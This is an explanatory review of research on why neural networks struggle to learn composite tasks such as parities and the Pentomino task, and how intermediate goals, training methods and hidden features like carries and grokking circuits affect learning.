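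The evidence that training had stalled is mixed. The standard convolutional network got about half of its training images wrong, so it had learned almost nothing. But the two-part network without hints got every image right in the training sets of 20,000 and 40,000, so its training had not stalled, though it failed on new images. In 2013 Gülçehre and Bengio argued that the problem was optimisation. By 2016 they had added that hints also act as regularisation, which favours solutions that work on new data.

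Gülçehre and Bengio also trained two-part networks on a stream of new images, so the networks could not rely on memorising them. After 1,046,000 images, a network trained without hints still got 27.5% wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio treated this as a sign of difficulty, but the error had fallen a long way from 50%, and the run was short. The network that reached 12.4% error on the set of 80,000 images went through the set twenty times, for a total of 1.6 million image presentations.

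Separate evidence indicates that composing tasks can prevent a network from learning. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) stacked extra modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits and trained the whole stack on its final output. With one extra module, the stack reached nearly 99% accuracy but took much longer to train. Only one run in ten succeeded with three extra modules. With four, every run failed and the parameters stayed close to their starting values.

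### A small generic network solves the task

In July 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio asked whether a network without hints would eventually succeed if it trained for longer or had a different design. Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues (2016), in *Mollifying Networks*, made some progress with a generic six-layer network. They began training with a simplified, almost linear version of the network and gradually restored its full complexity. It reached 75.15% accuracy on the set of 80,000 images, compared with 69.5% for the same network without this method. The method makes early training easier but gives the network no hints about shapes.

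Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then solved the task with a small, fully connected network. It had five hidden layers of 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units, with no division into patches and no hints. They used four techniques, most of which had become common since the first experiments:

- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network over each batch of examples, much as the standardisation layer did.
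- Exponential linear units are an activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. Unlike the rectifiers in the original network, they let some negative values through.
- Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each parameter.
- Xavier initialisation sets the size of the starting parameters so that signals neither fade nor grow too much from layer to layer.

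The network reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images and got 1% wrong with the original 80,000. Ramapuram and Webb did not test the four techniques one at a time, so their result doesn't show which ones mattered or how much the choice of layer sizes contributed.

They also trained a reproduction of the original network, which made progress after more than 1,000 passes. If it used the same 486,000 images, that is roughly half a billion presentations, about 300 times as many as in the original twenty passes through 80,000 images. A researcher who stopped at twenty passes, or even at 500, would have seen only a plateau.

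However, the reproduction probably differs from the original. Ramapuram and Webb describe a fully connected network with layers of 2,050, 11 and 1,024 units, trained with the Adadelta optimiser. In the 2016 paper, the first two numbers are the layer sizes for each patch, so the upper part receives 704 numbers rather than 11, and the network was trained with a fixed learning rate. Ramapuram and Webb also say that their own network has 98.5% fewer parameters than the original, which is about right if all 2,050 units take the whole image as input. If the shared patch network is counted once, the original has roughly 0.9 million parameters and the saving is nearer 85%. Their long run therefore shows that a network of this general kind can leave the plateau very late, but it doesn't show that the original would have done so.

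Ramapuram and Webb's account of the earlier results could also mislead. They give 5.3% training error and 6.7% test error as Gülçehre and Bengio's best result, and attribute it to a "two-stage network" with structural information built in. In the 2016 results, these figures belong to the larger two-part network trained without hints. The network with hints made no training errors and had 0.01% error on new images. So Gülçehre and Bengio had already shown that a network could largely learn the task from the final answer, provided its structure matched the patches. Ramapuram and Webb showed that a network could also learn it without that structure.

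### What the learner needs

A finding that a task "cannot be learned without the intermediate goal" applies only to the learner, optimiser and length of training tested. On the Pentomino task, enlarging the two-part network and tuning its training cut its error without hints from 12.4% to 6.7%, and a different generic network with a different optimiser cut the error from about 50% to 1%. The amount of data also mattered. The same qualification applies to the failures to evolve EQU in Avida.

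An intermediate goal can be very useful even when it isn't necessary. With 40,000 images, hints reduced the error of the two-part network from 36% to 3.1%. The size of this reduction is a better measure of a hint's value than a verdict of success or failure, provided that the researcher tunes the learner without hints just as carefully. Gülçehre and Bengio did try 120 settings for the network without hints, but all of them belonged to one family of networks, and none included the techniques that later worked.

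A network that succeeds without hints may still have learned the intermediate step. In 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio thought it very likely that their larger network was learning to detect particular shapes in the patches, although they hadn't explicitly trained it to. If so, naming shapes was part of the solution but didn't have to be taught. Accuracy can't show whether a network does this, and Ramapuram and Webb did not report what their network's layers computed.

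Composition remained difficult even after their solution. They then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which a network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be matched into pairs of the same kind. With eight symbols drawn from four kinds, a simple network could learn to name the symbols perfectly, and another could easily answer the question from a count of each kind. Yet when standard image networks had to learn both steps from the final answer, none exceeded 92% accuracy after 100 million images. Ramapuram and Webb then built a network that adds up evidence for each type of feature across the whole image. It reached 100% in all ten runs, again without hints, so whether the composite task was learnable once more depended on the network.

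A claim that covers every network needs a proof. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives one for random parities, a family of functions for which the gradient carries almost no information about the right answer. Neither study of the Pentomino task includes such a proof.

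## Parity functions and the parts that make them learnable

A parity function computes whether the number of 1s among some of the bits in a string is odd or even. XOR, which the Pentomino comparison resembled, is the parity of two bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that random parities are hard to learn with gradient training. Researchers can add simpler terms to a parity and calculate how much each one should shorten training, so the theory of intermediate goals is more exact for parities than for most tasks.

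### Why a nearly correct guess earns nothing

The mathematics is simpler with +1 and −1 in place of the bits 0 and 1. An input is then a list of *d* variables, *x*₁ to *x*_d, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The right answer *y* is the product of *k* of them, for example *y* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The learner is given many inputs with their answers, but not the list of variables in the product.

Suppose a learner has found two of the three variables and predicts *x*₁*x*₂. It is right when *x*₃ is +1 and wrong when *x*₃ is −1, so it does no better than guessing. The same is true of any wrong set of variables, because two different products agree on exactly half of all inputs. If a network outputs *a* times a wrong product, its average squared error is 1 + *a*², which is lowest at *a* = 0. Training therefore pushes *a* towards 0, however many of the right variables the product includes. With the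 right product, the error is (1 − *a*)², and training pushes *a* towards 1.

There are 161,700 ways to choose three variables from 100, and a learner that tests these sets one at a time can't tell when a wrong set is nearly right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a number of examples proportional to *k* log *d* is enough to identify the right *k* variables among *d*. If all the examples have correct answers, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations finds the set quickly. The problem is hard for methods that learn from averages over many examples, as gradient descent does.

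A neural network does get a faint signal, because it doesn't have to test whole products. Barak and colleagues calculated this for a single unit that adds all the variables with equal weights and switches on if the sum is not negative. The gradient for the weight on *x*ᵢ depends on the average of *y* times *x*ᵢ over the inputs that switch the unit on. Multiplying *y* by *x*ᵢ cancels *x*ᵢ if it is already in the product, leaving *k* − 1 variables, and otherwise adds it, making *k* + 1. The unit's state correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant variables.

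The size of this signal is about *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2) for a relevant variable and *d*^(−(*k*+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. With 100 variables and *k* = 4, that is roughly 0.001 compared with 0.00001. Distinguishing the signal from random variation takes on the order of *d*^(*k*−1) examples, or a million in this example. Each variable added to the product here makes the signal ten times smaller and requires a hundred times as many examples.

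### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four variables out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, all the main designs succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose quickly.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that such a curve does not come from random search, in which training wanders until it happens to hit the right variables. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but none of their million runs succeeded near the start. How long a run took depended mostly on its starting parameters and much less on the examples drawn afterwards. Widening the network would give a random search more attempts at once, but it soon stopped making training faster.

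They also looked for progress inside the networks by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually during the plateau, while the loss and accuracy hardly moved, and it distinguished these runs from runs trained on random answers.

A simplified network shows how gradual growth can produce a sudden jump. It divides the variables into *k* groups with one relevant variable in each, computes a weighted sum within each group, and multiplies the sums. On average, the weights on irrelevant variables get no gradient. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at 1 they stay equal, and for *k* = 4 each follows

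d*w*/d*t* = *w*³.

A weight that obeys this equation takes a time of ½(1 − 1/*w*²) to grow from 1 to *w*. It spends three quarters of the total time doubling, then grows much faster. With 100 variables in four groups of 25, accuracy is still about 52% when 90% of the time has passed. Barak and colleagues proved that when *k* is at least 3, the share of time such a network spends with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the number of variables grows.

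So in these networks the ability builds up throughout the plateau, and only the score changes abruptly. The proof for an ordinary two-layer network requires a special set of starting weights and about *d*^*k* examples per update, whereas some networks in the experiments learned with one example per update. The plateau also depends on the network's design, since the error fell steadily from the beginning in two of the designs, both with polynomial activation functions.

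### How a staircase function exposes its variables

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied what happens when the target contains shorter products as well as the long one. Their staircase function is

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*_k.

The answer is now a number, not just +1 or −1. With three terms, a network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 3, because the terms are uncorrelated and each contributes 1. The network can then learn them in order:

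1. The term *x*₁ is a single variable, so the weights on *x*₁ get a strong gradient from the start. Once the network has learned this term, the error is 2.
2. The term *x*₁*x*₂ is uncorrelated with *x*₂ over all inputs. But among inputs with *x*₁ = +1, it equals *x*₂. The network now has units that respond to *x*₁, and those that are active mainly when *x*₁ = +1 get a clear gradient on *x*₂. Learning this term brings the error down to 1.
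3. Among inputs with *x*₁*x*₂ = +1, the last term equals *x*₃. The network can find *x*₃ in the same way, and the error falls to 0.

The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone provides no such route. Nothing leads the network to respond to *x*₁. Even if the network did respond to it, the target on inputs with *x*₁ = +1 would be *x*₂*x*₃, and neither *x*₂ nor *x*₃ alone correlates with that product.

Abbe and colleagues tested this with 30 variables and a product of ten of them. A five-layer network learned the ten-term staircase almost perfectly, but the same network with the same settings made no progress on the ten-variable product alone. They also measured how strongly the network's output correlated with each term of the staircase during training, and found that it learned the terms from shortest to longest.

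The staircase resembles the Avida experiment in which performing any of the nine functions earned energy throughout the run. The network is trained only on the total, with no separate information about the parts, but learning any part reduces the network's error. The staircase experiment therefore shows that useful shorter products can make a long one learnable.

### Leap complexity

A function can help in this way without being a perfect staircase. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a more general condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one variable that no earlier term contains. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ has the property, but *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ does not, because *x*₃*x*₄ adds two new variables wherever it is placed in the order.

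The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ also has the property, although it contains no products of two or three variables. Each variable appears on its own, so the network can identify the four relevant variables before it learns their product. It then has only 16 combinations of values to fit. The shorter products in a staircase therefore help mainly by identifying the relevant variables, and anything else that identifies those variables could help in the same way.

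Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to *d* only if the function has this property. Nearly all functions with the property can be learned at that rate. The exceptions have coefficients that satisfy exact relationships, such as certain symmetries, which randomly chosen coefficients would almost never satisfy. The theorem assumes a very wide network, independent +1 and −1 inputs, a fixed number of relevant variables as *d* grows, and training that uses each example once.

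To deal with functions that lack the property, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced leap complexity. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from one example or a small random batch.) Write *S*ᵢ for the set of variables in the *i*-th term. Then

Leap = min over orderings of max over *i* of |*S*ᵢ \ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ᵢ₋₁)|.

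The leap is the largest number of new variables that any single term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

- For the staircase *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, taking the terms from left to right adds one variable each time, so the leap is 1.
- For *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone there is only one term, and all its variables are new, so the leap is 3.
- For *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, starting with *x*₁ leaves three new variables for the long term. Starting with the long term would bring in four at once. The leap is therefore 3.

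Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes about *d*^(Leap − 1) steps, with a minimum of about *d*, if each step uses one new example. This estimate ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so the last column below gives only a rough scale.

| Function | Leap | Steps | With *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1 | *d* | 100 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | *d*² | 10,000 |
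| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 3 | *d*² | 10,000 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 4 | *d*³ | 1 million |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | *d*² | 10,000 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | *d*⁵ | 10 billion |

Adding the intermediate term *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ to the six-variable product cuts the expected number of steps by a factor of a million. Adding only *x*₁ would cut it by a factor of 100, because the other five variables would still have to be learned together. The largest number of variables that must be learned at once determines the training time, so making an already easy part easier makes little difference.

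Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result than the conjecture. Their theorem applies to inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution and to a two-layer network with a smooth activation function. Each term of the target function must contain the previous one and raise the degree by at least two. The training procedure updates the first layer before the second and keeps the weights from growing too large. Under these conditions, the first layer learns the relevant variables in sequence, taking about *d*^(Leap − 1) steps in total.

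An experiment without these restrictions gave the predicted pattern. The target had four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 variables, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The experimenters trained both layers together, with a constant step size. The network learned the terms in order, after roughly *d*, *d*³, *d*³ and *d*⁴ steps, with a plateau before each fall in the error. By the same formula, a target with only the 14-variable term would take about *d*¹³ steps, far more than any computer could run.

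### Teaching the intermediate steps

The staircase experiments add shorter products to the target. A teacher can also leave the hard task unchanged and supply the shorter products as extra labels. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) did this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* for the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. They grouped the relevant bits into pairs and labelled each pair with its parity, then did the same for groups of four, and so on up to the whole set. The model reads the input, predicts these labels one after another, and then gives the answer. During training it receives the correct earlier labels, but during testing it uses its own predictions.

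With 32 bits, 16 of them relevant, the model makes 15 predictions, including the answer. Without labels for the intermediate predictions, it has to find the right set of 16 bits among about 601 million possible sets. With those labels, it has to find the right pair of bits among 496 for each of the first eight predictions, and the right two earlier predictions to combine for each later one.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, can learn the task with intermediate labels in a number of updates polynomial in *d*. Mistakes can carry over from one prediction to the next, but the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 15 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, that is at most 1.5%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that without the intermediate labels, the number of updates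 grows exponentially for gradient descent on the full data. Stochastic gradient descent, however, can learn parities efficiently if its starting parameters are specially designed.

In an experiment, Wies and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that was as large as BERT-base. Without the labels, it learned nothing on the 32-bit task in more than two million steps, but with them it learned easily. When a model did learn one of these parities, its accuracy rose abruptly, exceeding 95% soon after it passed 60%.

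They also proved, more generally, that the network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, if it is trained with the right intermediate labels. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the teacher labels the output of every gate, so each label depends on only a few earlier ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and answers alone.

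Intermediate labels can therefore determine whether a task is learnable. But producing them requires a complete method for solving the task, so the theorem doesn't help anyone discover the right steps. The number of labels in the parity task also grows with the number of bits, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number would give a similar advantage.

*Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) uses a different intermediate step. Chain of thought means writing out intermediate results before the answer. The paper's parity examples first list the variables with the irrelevant ones blanked out, then give the product of the rest. The first step identifies the relevant variables without multiplying any of them.

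They studied learning from examples in a model's prompt, with no change to its parameters. In their theory, the learner fits each step with a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. No such sum can represent every parity when the number of variables is large, so the task is unlearnable in one step, however many examples the prompt contains. Adding the intermediate step makes it learnable. This meaning of "unlearnable" differs from the one in the work of Wies and colleagues, where gradient descent would take too long to find the answer.

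Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, using ten variables and 100 examples in each prompt. They drew 100 parities at random for each value of *k*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Relevant variables (*k*) | Without the intermediate step | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 95 |
| 4 | 54 | 94 |
| 6 | 48 | 73 |
| 8 | 52 | 58 |
| 10 | 51 | 50 |

The intermediate step helped greatly with four variables and not at all with ten. We should expect this, because when all ten variables are relevant there is nothing to blank out, so the step just repeats the input and GPT-4o still has to multiply ten variables at once. The partial products used by Wies and colleagues identify the variables and also split up the multiplication, which matters when the product is long.

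In the theory of Yang and colleagues, the hardest step determines how many examples the learner needs. They also tested this on chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with ten worked examples per prompt. GPT-4o solved 56% of eight-operation chains when the examples showed every intermediate result, and none when they showed only the final result. It solved 35% of two-operation chains with the middle result hidden, so hiding one result lowered accuracy more than adding six visible steps did.

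Accuracy still fell with length. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time on a single operation but only 56% of the time on eight. If each step had an independent 97% chance of being right, it would have been right on all eight about 78% of the time. Later steps may be harder because repeated multiplication produces large numbers. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, and Yang and colleagues warn that errors can build up quickly as chains get longer. Splitting the hardest step helps only if it prevents more errors than the extra steps add.

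### Changing the training method instead

Leap complexity assumes that training uses each example once. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) instead analysed two-layer networks that take two gradient steps on each example before moving to the next. They showed that, for most functions of a few hidden directions in bell-curve inputs, the network finds these directions in a number of steps roughly proportional to *d*, even if the leap is large.

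Repetition helps because the first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the answer *y*, so the gradient in the second step depends on higher powers of *y* as well as on *y* itself. Suppose *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*, where *x* is the input's component along an unknown direction. Here *y* is uncorrelated with *x*, and a network trained on each example only once needs about *d*² steps to find the direction. But *y*³ does correlate with *x*, so a network that can use *y*³ gets a direct signal.

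For a parity, *y* is always +1 or −1, so *y*² is 1, *y*³ is *y*, and higher powers add no new information. Arnaboldi and colleagues count sparse parities (those with few relevant variables) among the functions that stay hard. They also found that a network can learn some of the hard functions in sequence, when the directions it has already found help it find the others. The staircase mechanism therefore still applies, but a large leap no longer implies that a function is hard to learn.

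Another way to shorten the plateau is to change how training uses the gradient. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into separate directions, each with its own size. Ordinary gradient descent moves quickly along directions with large sizes and very slowly along those with small ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) proposes keeping the directions but making their sizes equal. If the gradient is *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *S* contains the sizes, the method uses *UV*ᵀ instead.

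The experiments tested the modified method, which involved no intermediate goal, on parities of 2 variables out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. With ordinary gradient descent, accuracy on unseen examples plateaued for a long time. With the modified method, it typically rose within a few passes through the data, and the same happened for modular addition.

This result fits Barak and colleagues' finding that there is a weak but useful signal during the plateau. As with the Pentomino task, a long plateau under one optimiser doesn't show that a task needs an intermediate goal.

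The experiments don't show that the method would help a network learn a product of ten or more variables. The mathematical analysis by Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob covers a linear problem with two input variables, not parity. Their method also takes extra computation because it has to split up the gradient matrix at each step. In practice, they switch back to ordinary gradient descent once the plateau ends.

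### Stepwise learning without component tasks

The loss can fall in steps even when nobody has built the task from simpler parts. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains this with saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving the parameters in the right direction would lower the loss. Training slows near a saddle point, which produces a plateau in the loss, and speeds up again as the parameters move away.

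These saddles come from smaller networks. When a network with one hidden unit is at its best solution, adding a second unit that contributes nothing leaves the network's function unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the larger network's gradient is still zero. This point is usually a saddle, because the larger network could do better by using the second unit. A network with many units therefore has saddles that match the best solutions with one unit, with two, and so on.

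A network can also behave like a smaller one as it moves between saddles. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Training that starts near such an arrangement can move from a solution with one effective unit to one with two, then three. The proofs about saddles and matching units cover fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, where a unit is a neuron, a filter or an attention head, respectively.

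Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why training may add effective units a few at a time. One applies to linear networks and comes from the data. Weights that start at a small size *ε* grow exponentially, at a rate *s*₁ along the direction most strongly correlated with the answer and *s*₂ along the second most correlated. When the weights along the first direction reach a size of about 1, those along the second are still only about *ε*^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). If *ε* = 0.001 and *s*₂ is half of *s*₁, that is about 0.03, so the network has learned the first direction but barely started learning the second. If the rates were equal, it would learn both together and there would be one fewer plateau.

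In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, plateaus arise because units that start slightly larger grow much faster than the rest. The theory therefore predicts that changing the data or the initial weights will change the number and length of the plateaus. Zhang and colleagues worked out these dynamics for two-layer linear and quadratic networks, partly by informal argument.

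Each stage in this theory is defined by the number of effective units and may not correspond to any task a researcher would recognise. A loss curve with several steps is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning component tasks one after another. The staircase experiment provides stronger evidence because Abbe and colleagues knew the terms in advance and tracked the network's correlation with each one.

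## What forms inside a network while its score is flat

The usual way of adding numbers produces intermediate results, such as carries. Since addition has no predefined list of terms to track, as a staircase function does, a researcher can look for these results inside the network and record when they appear during training.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate results of this kind in networks trained on exact, well-understood problems. They found that networks often hold useful intermediate results while the loss is still almost flat, and called these results quiet features.

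### Ten tasks and 18,544 training runs

Two of the ten tasks are adding and multiplying binary numbers. Five concern graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines: two ways of visiting every point, finding a shortest path, ordering the points so that every arrow leads forwards, and joining all the points with the smallest total length of line. The other three are finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum (maximum subarray), choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and taking a majority vote among the majority votes of four groups.

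The networks were small Transformers with 4 or 16 layers. Each task took between 1,316 and 3,565 training runs, with budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (10¹⁶ for multiplication). For each budget, Naidu and colleagues tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate and kept the one with the lowest loss. No network saw the same example twice, so memorising answers would not have helped.

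On six of the tasks, the best loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then dropped steeply. For multiplication and one of the graph searches it declined slowly before the drop, and for the other four it stayed roughly constant. Exact-match scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many reported jumps, cannot explain the drop, because the loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer. These curves compare separate networks, each trained from scratch on a different budget, but Naidu and colleagues found the same shape within individual runs. For maximum subarray, the shape also depended on the size of the problem, with a sudden drop only for lists of more than 16 numbers.

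### How a probe detects a carry

At each position in a sequence, a Transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A linear probe is a separate formula that predicts some quantity from this list. For a carry, which is either 0 or 1, the probe computes a weighted sum *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the list. The carry is probably 1 if the result is positive and probably 0 if it is negative. Training the probe sets *w* and *b* without changing the network.

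Naidu and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position on 10,000 examples the network had not seen. For each position they kept the best-fitting layer's probe, then tested it on 1,000 more examples. A probe might succeed because the inputs are still present in scrambled form, so they repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random parameters. A probe is evidence that training has produced something only if it beats this baseline.

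While the loss was still in its slow phase, probes detected the carry in addition and multiplication. In the same phase, they detected whether the previous number was negative in maximum subarray. They also detected the queue in breadth-first search, which visits points in order of their distance from the start and uses the queue to list those waiting to be visited. Features for early positions usually formed first, but in breadth-first search, features for later positions did.

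Other quantities became detectable only as the loss fell or afterwards. Naidu and colleagues call these loud features. One is the largest sum of any stretch of numbers ending at the current one, which the standard method for maximum subarray updates at every step. In the 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues also reported that features did not always appear in the order the standard method computes them. Some pairs seemed to emerge together even though one feature depends on the other.

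### Why a correct carry barely lowers the loss

In these experiments the network reads and writes binary numbers starting from the ones digit, so it can add in the same order as a person does. The table shows 7 + 3.

| Place | Bit of 7 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Answer bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

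The answer bits stand for 2 + 8 = 10. In the first four rows, each answer bit is the parity of the two input bits and the carry, so the network has to combine all three. Suppose it has computed that the carry into the 4s place is 1, but has not learned to combine this with the input bits. Among all additions with that carry, the answer bit is 1 half the time, so the network can do no better than predict 50%. Its loss is then ln 2, or 0.693, the same as it would be without the carry.

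Combining the input bits without the carry doesn't help much either. For 7 + 3 it gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which has three of the five bits wrong. A carry alone determines only the last answer bit, which is one of 17 in a 16-bit addition.

Even a network that combines all three bits gains very little from an unreliable carry. If its carry is right with probability ½ + *δ*, the lowest loss it can achieve on that bit is about 0.693 − 2*δ*² for small *δ*. A carry that is right 60% of the time reduces the loss by only 3%, from 0.693 to 0.673. At 75%, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy, the reduction is still only 19%, but at 99% it is 92%.

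This explanation accounts for a flat curve only if some ingredient is missing or unreliable at nearly every place. If a network fully learned one place after another, its average loss would fall by a similar amount each time, and its curve would slope or descend in steps. Naidu and colleagues suggest that large networks have enough spare capacity to hold partial results until they can combine them, but they did not test this.

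### Removing the carry from a trained network

To find out whether the networks use what the probes detect, Naidu and colleagues made the smallest change to the residual stream that leaves the probe undecided between 0 and 1. This replaces *x* with

*x*\* = *x* − ((*w*·*x* + *b*)/‖*w*‖²) *w*.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction.

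| Task | Quantity removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
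| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

The trained networks clearly use the carry direction, but it isn't their only source of the carry. With that direction removed, the 16-bit network still got every bit right in 58.8% of sums, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy per bit. If it had lost the carry completely, it would have been at chance on nearly every bit and got almost no sums right. The network may recompute the carry in a later layer, or also store it in directions that the probe missed.

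The results for the next input bit are harder to explain. Removing it had no effect at 16 bits, a severe effect at 32 and a small one at 64. The networks were trained separately, so they may have found different ways to access the input. The paper also groups this bit inconsistently, with the loud features in a chart but with the quiet ones in the ablation table.

Naidu and colleagues performed the ablations on networks that had already learned the task, including addition networks that got every test sum right. The results therefore don't establish that the carry detected during the plateau caused the later drop in loss, although Naidu and colleagues claim this in their introduction. With the largest training budgets, many quiet features also became harder for the probes to detect again, though still easier than in an untrained network. Naidu and colleagues think the networks may have switched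 to another representation, in which case the carry in the finished network may not be the one that formed during the plateau. To test whether the early carry was needed, a researcher would have to interfere with it during training.

### Modular addition as rotation

In the best-known earlier study of this kind, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained network did modular addition, then measured how much of that mechanism was present earlier in training.

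The network was a one-layer Transformer that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. A sudden rise like this after a long stretch without visible progress is called grokking.

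Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as rotations:

1. It turns each input *a* into the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. Sums that differ by 113 give the same angle, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder.
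3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the key frequencies, giving some more weight than others.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would always score 0.998, while the right one scores 1. For *k* = 14, these are the answers 8 away from the correct one. At *k* = 35 the same answers score −0.99, so adding the scores across frequencies separates them clearly from the correct answer.

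Ablations on the finished network support this account. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

### Restricted and excluded loss

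Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation mechanism becomes good enough to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

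| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network changes how it answers pairs it already gets right, so the training score doesn't show the change. The score on unseen pairs doesn't show it either, because the network still adds the output of its memorised solution to the output of rotation. The memorised solution was fitted only to the training pairs, and on other pairs it adds errors that can outweigh the correct signal. Restricted loss filters out most of these errors, so it falls first.

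The errors disappear because of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if reducing it would make the training loss worse. Once rotation gives correct answers on the training pairs, memorisation is no longer needed, and weight decay removes it because it requires larger weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during this cleanup phase. The phases overlap, though. Restricted loss continued to fall during cleanup, so the rotation mechanism was still improving when the score rose.

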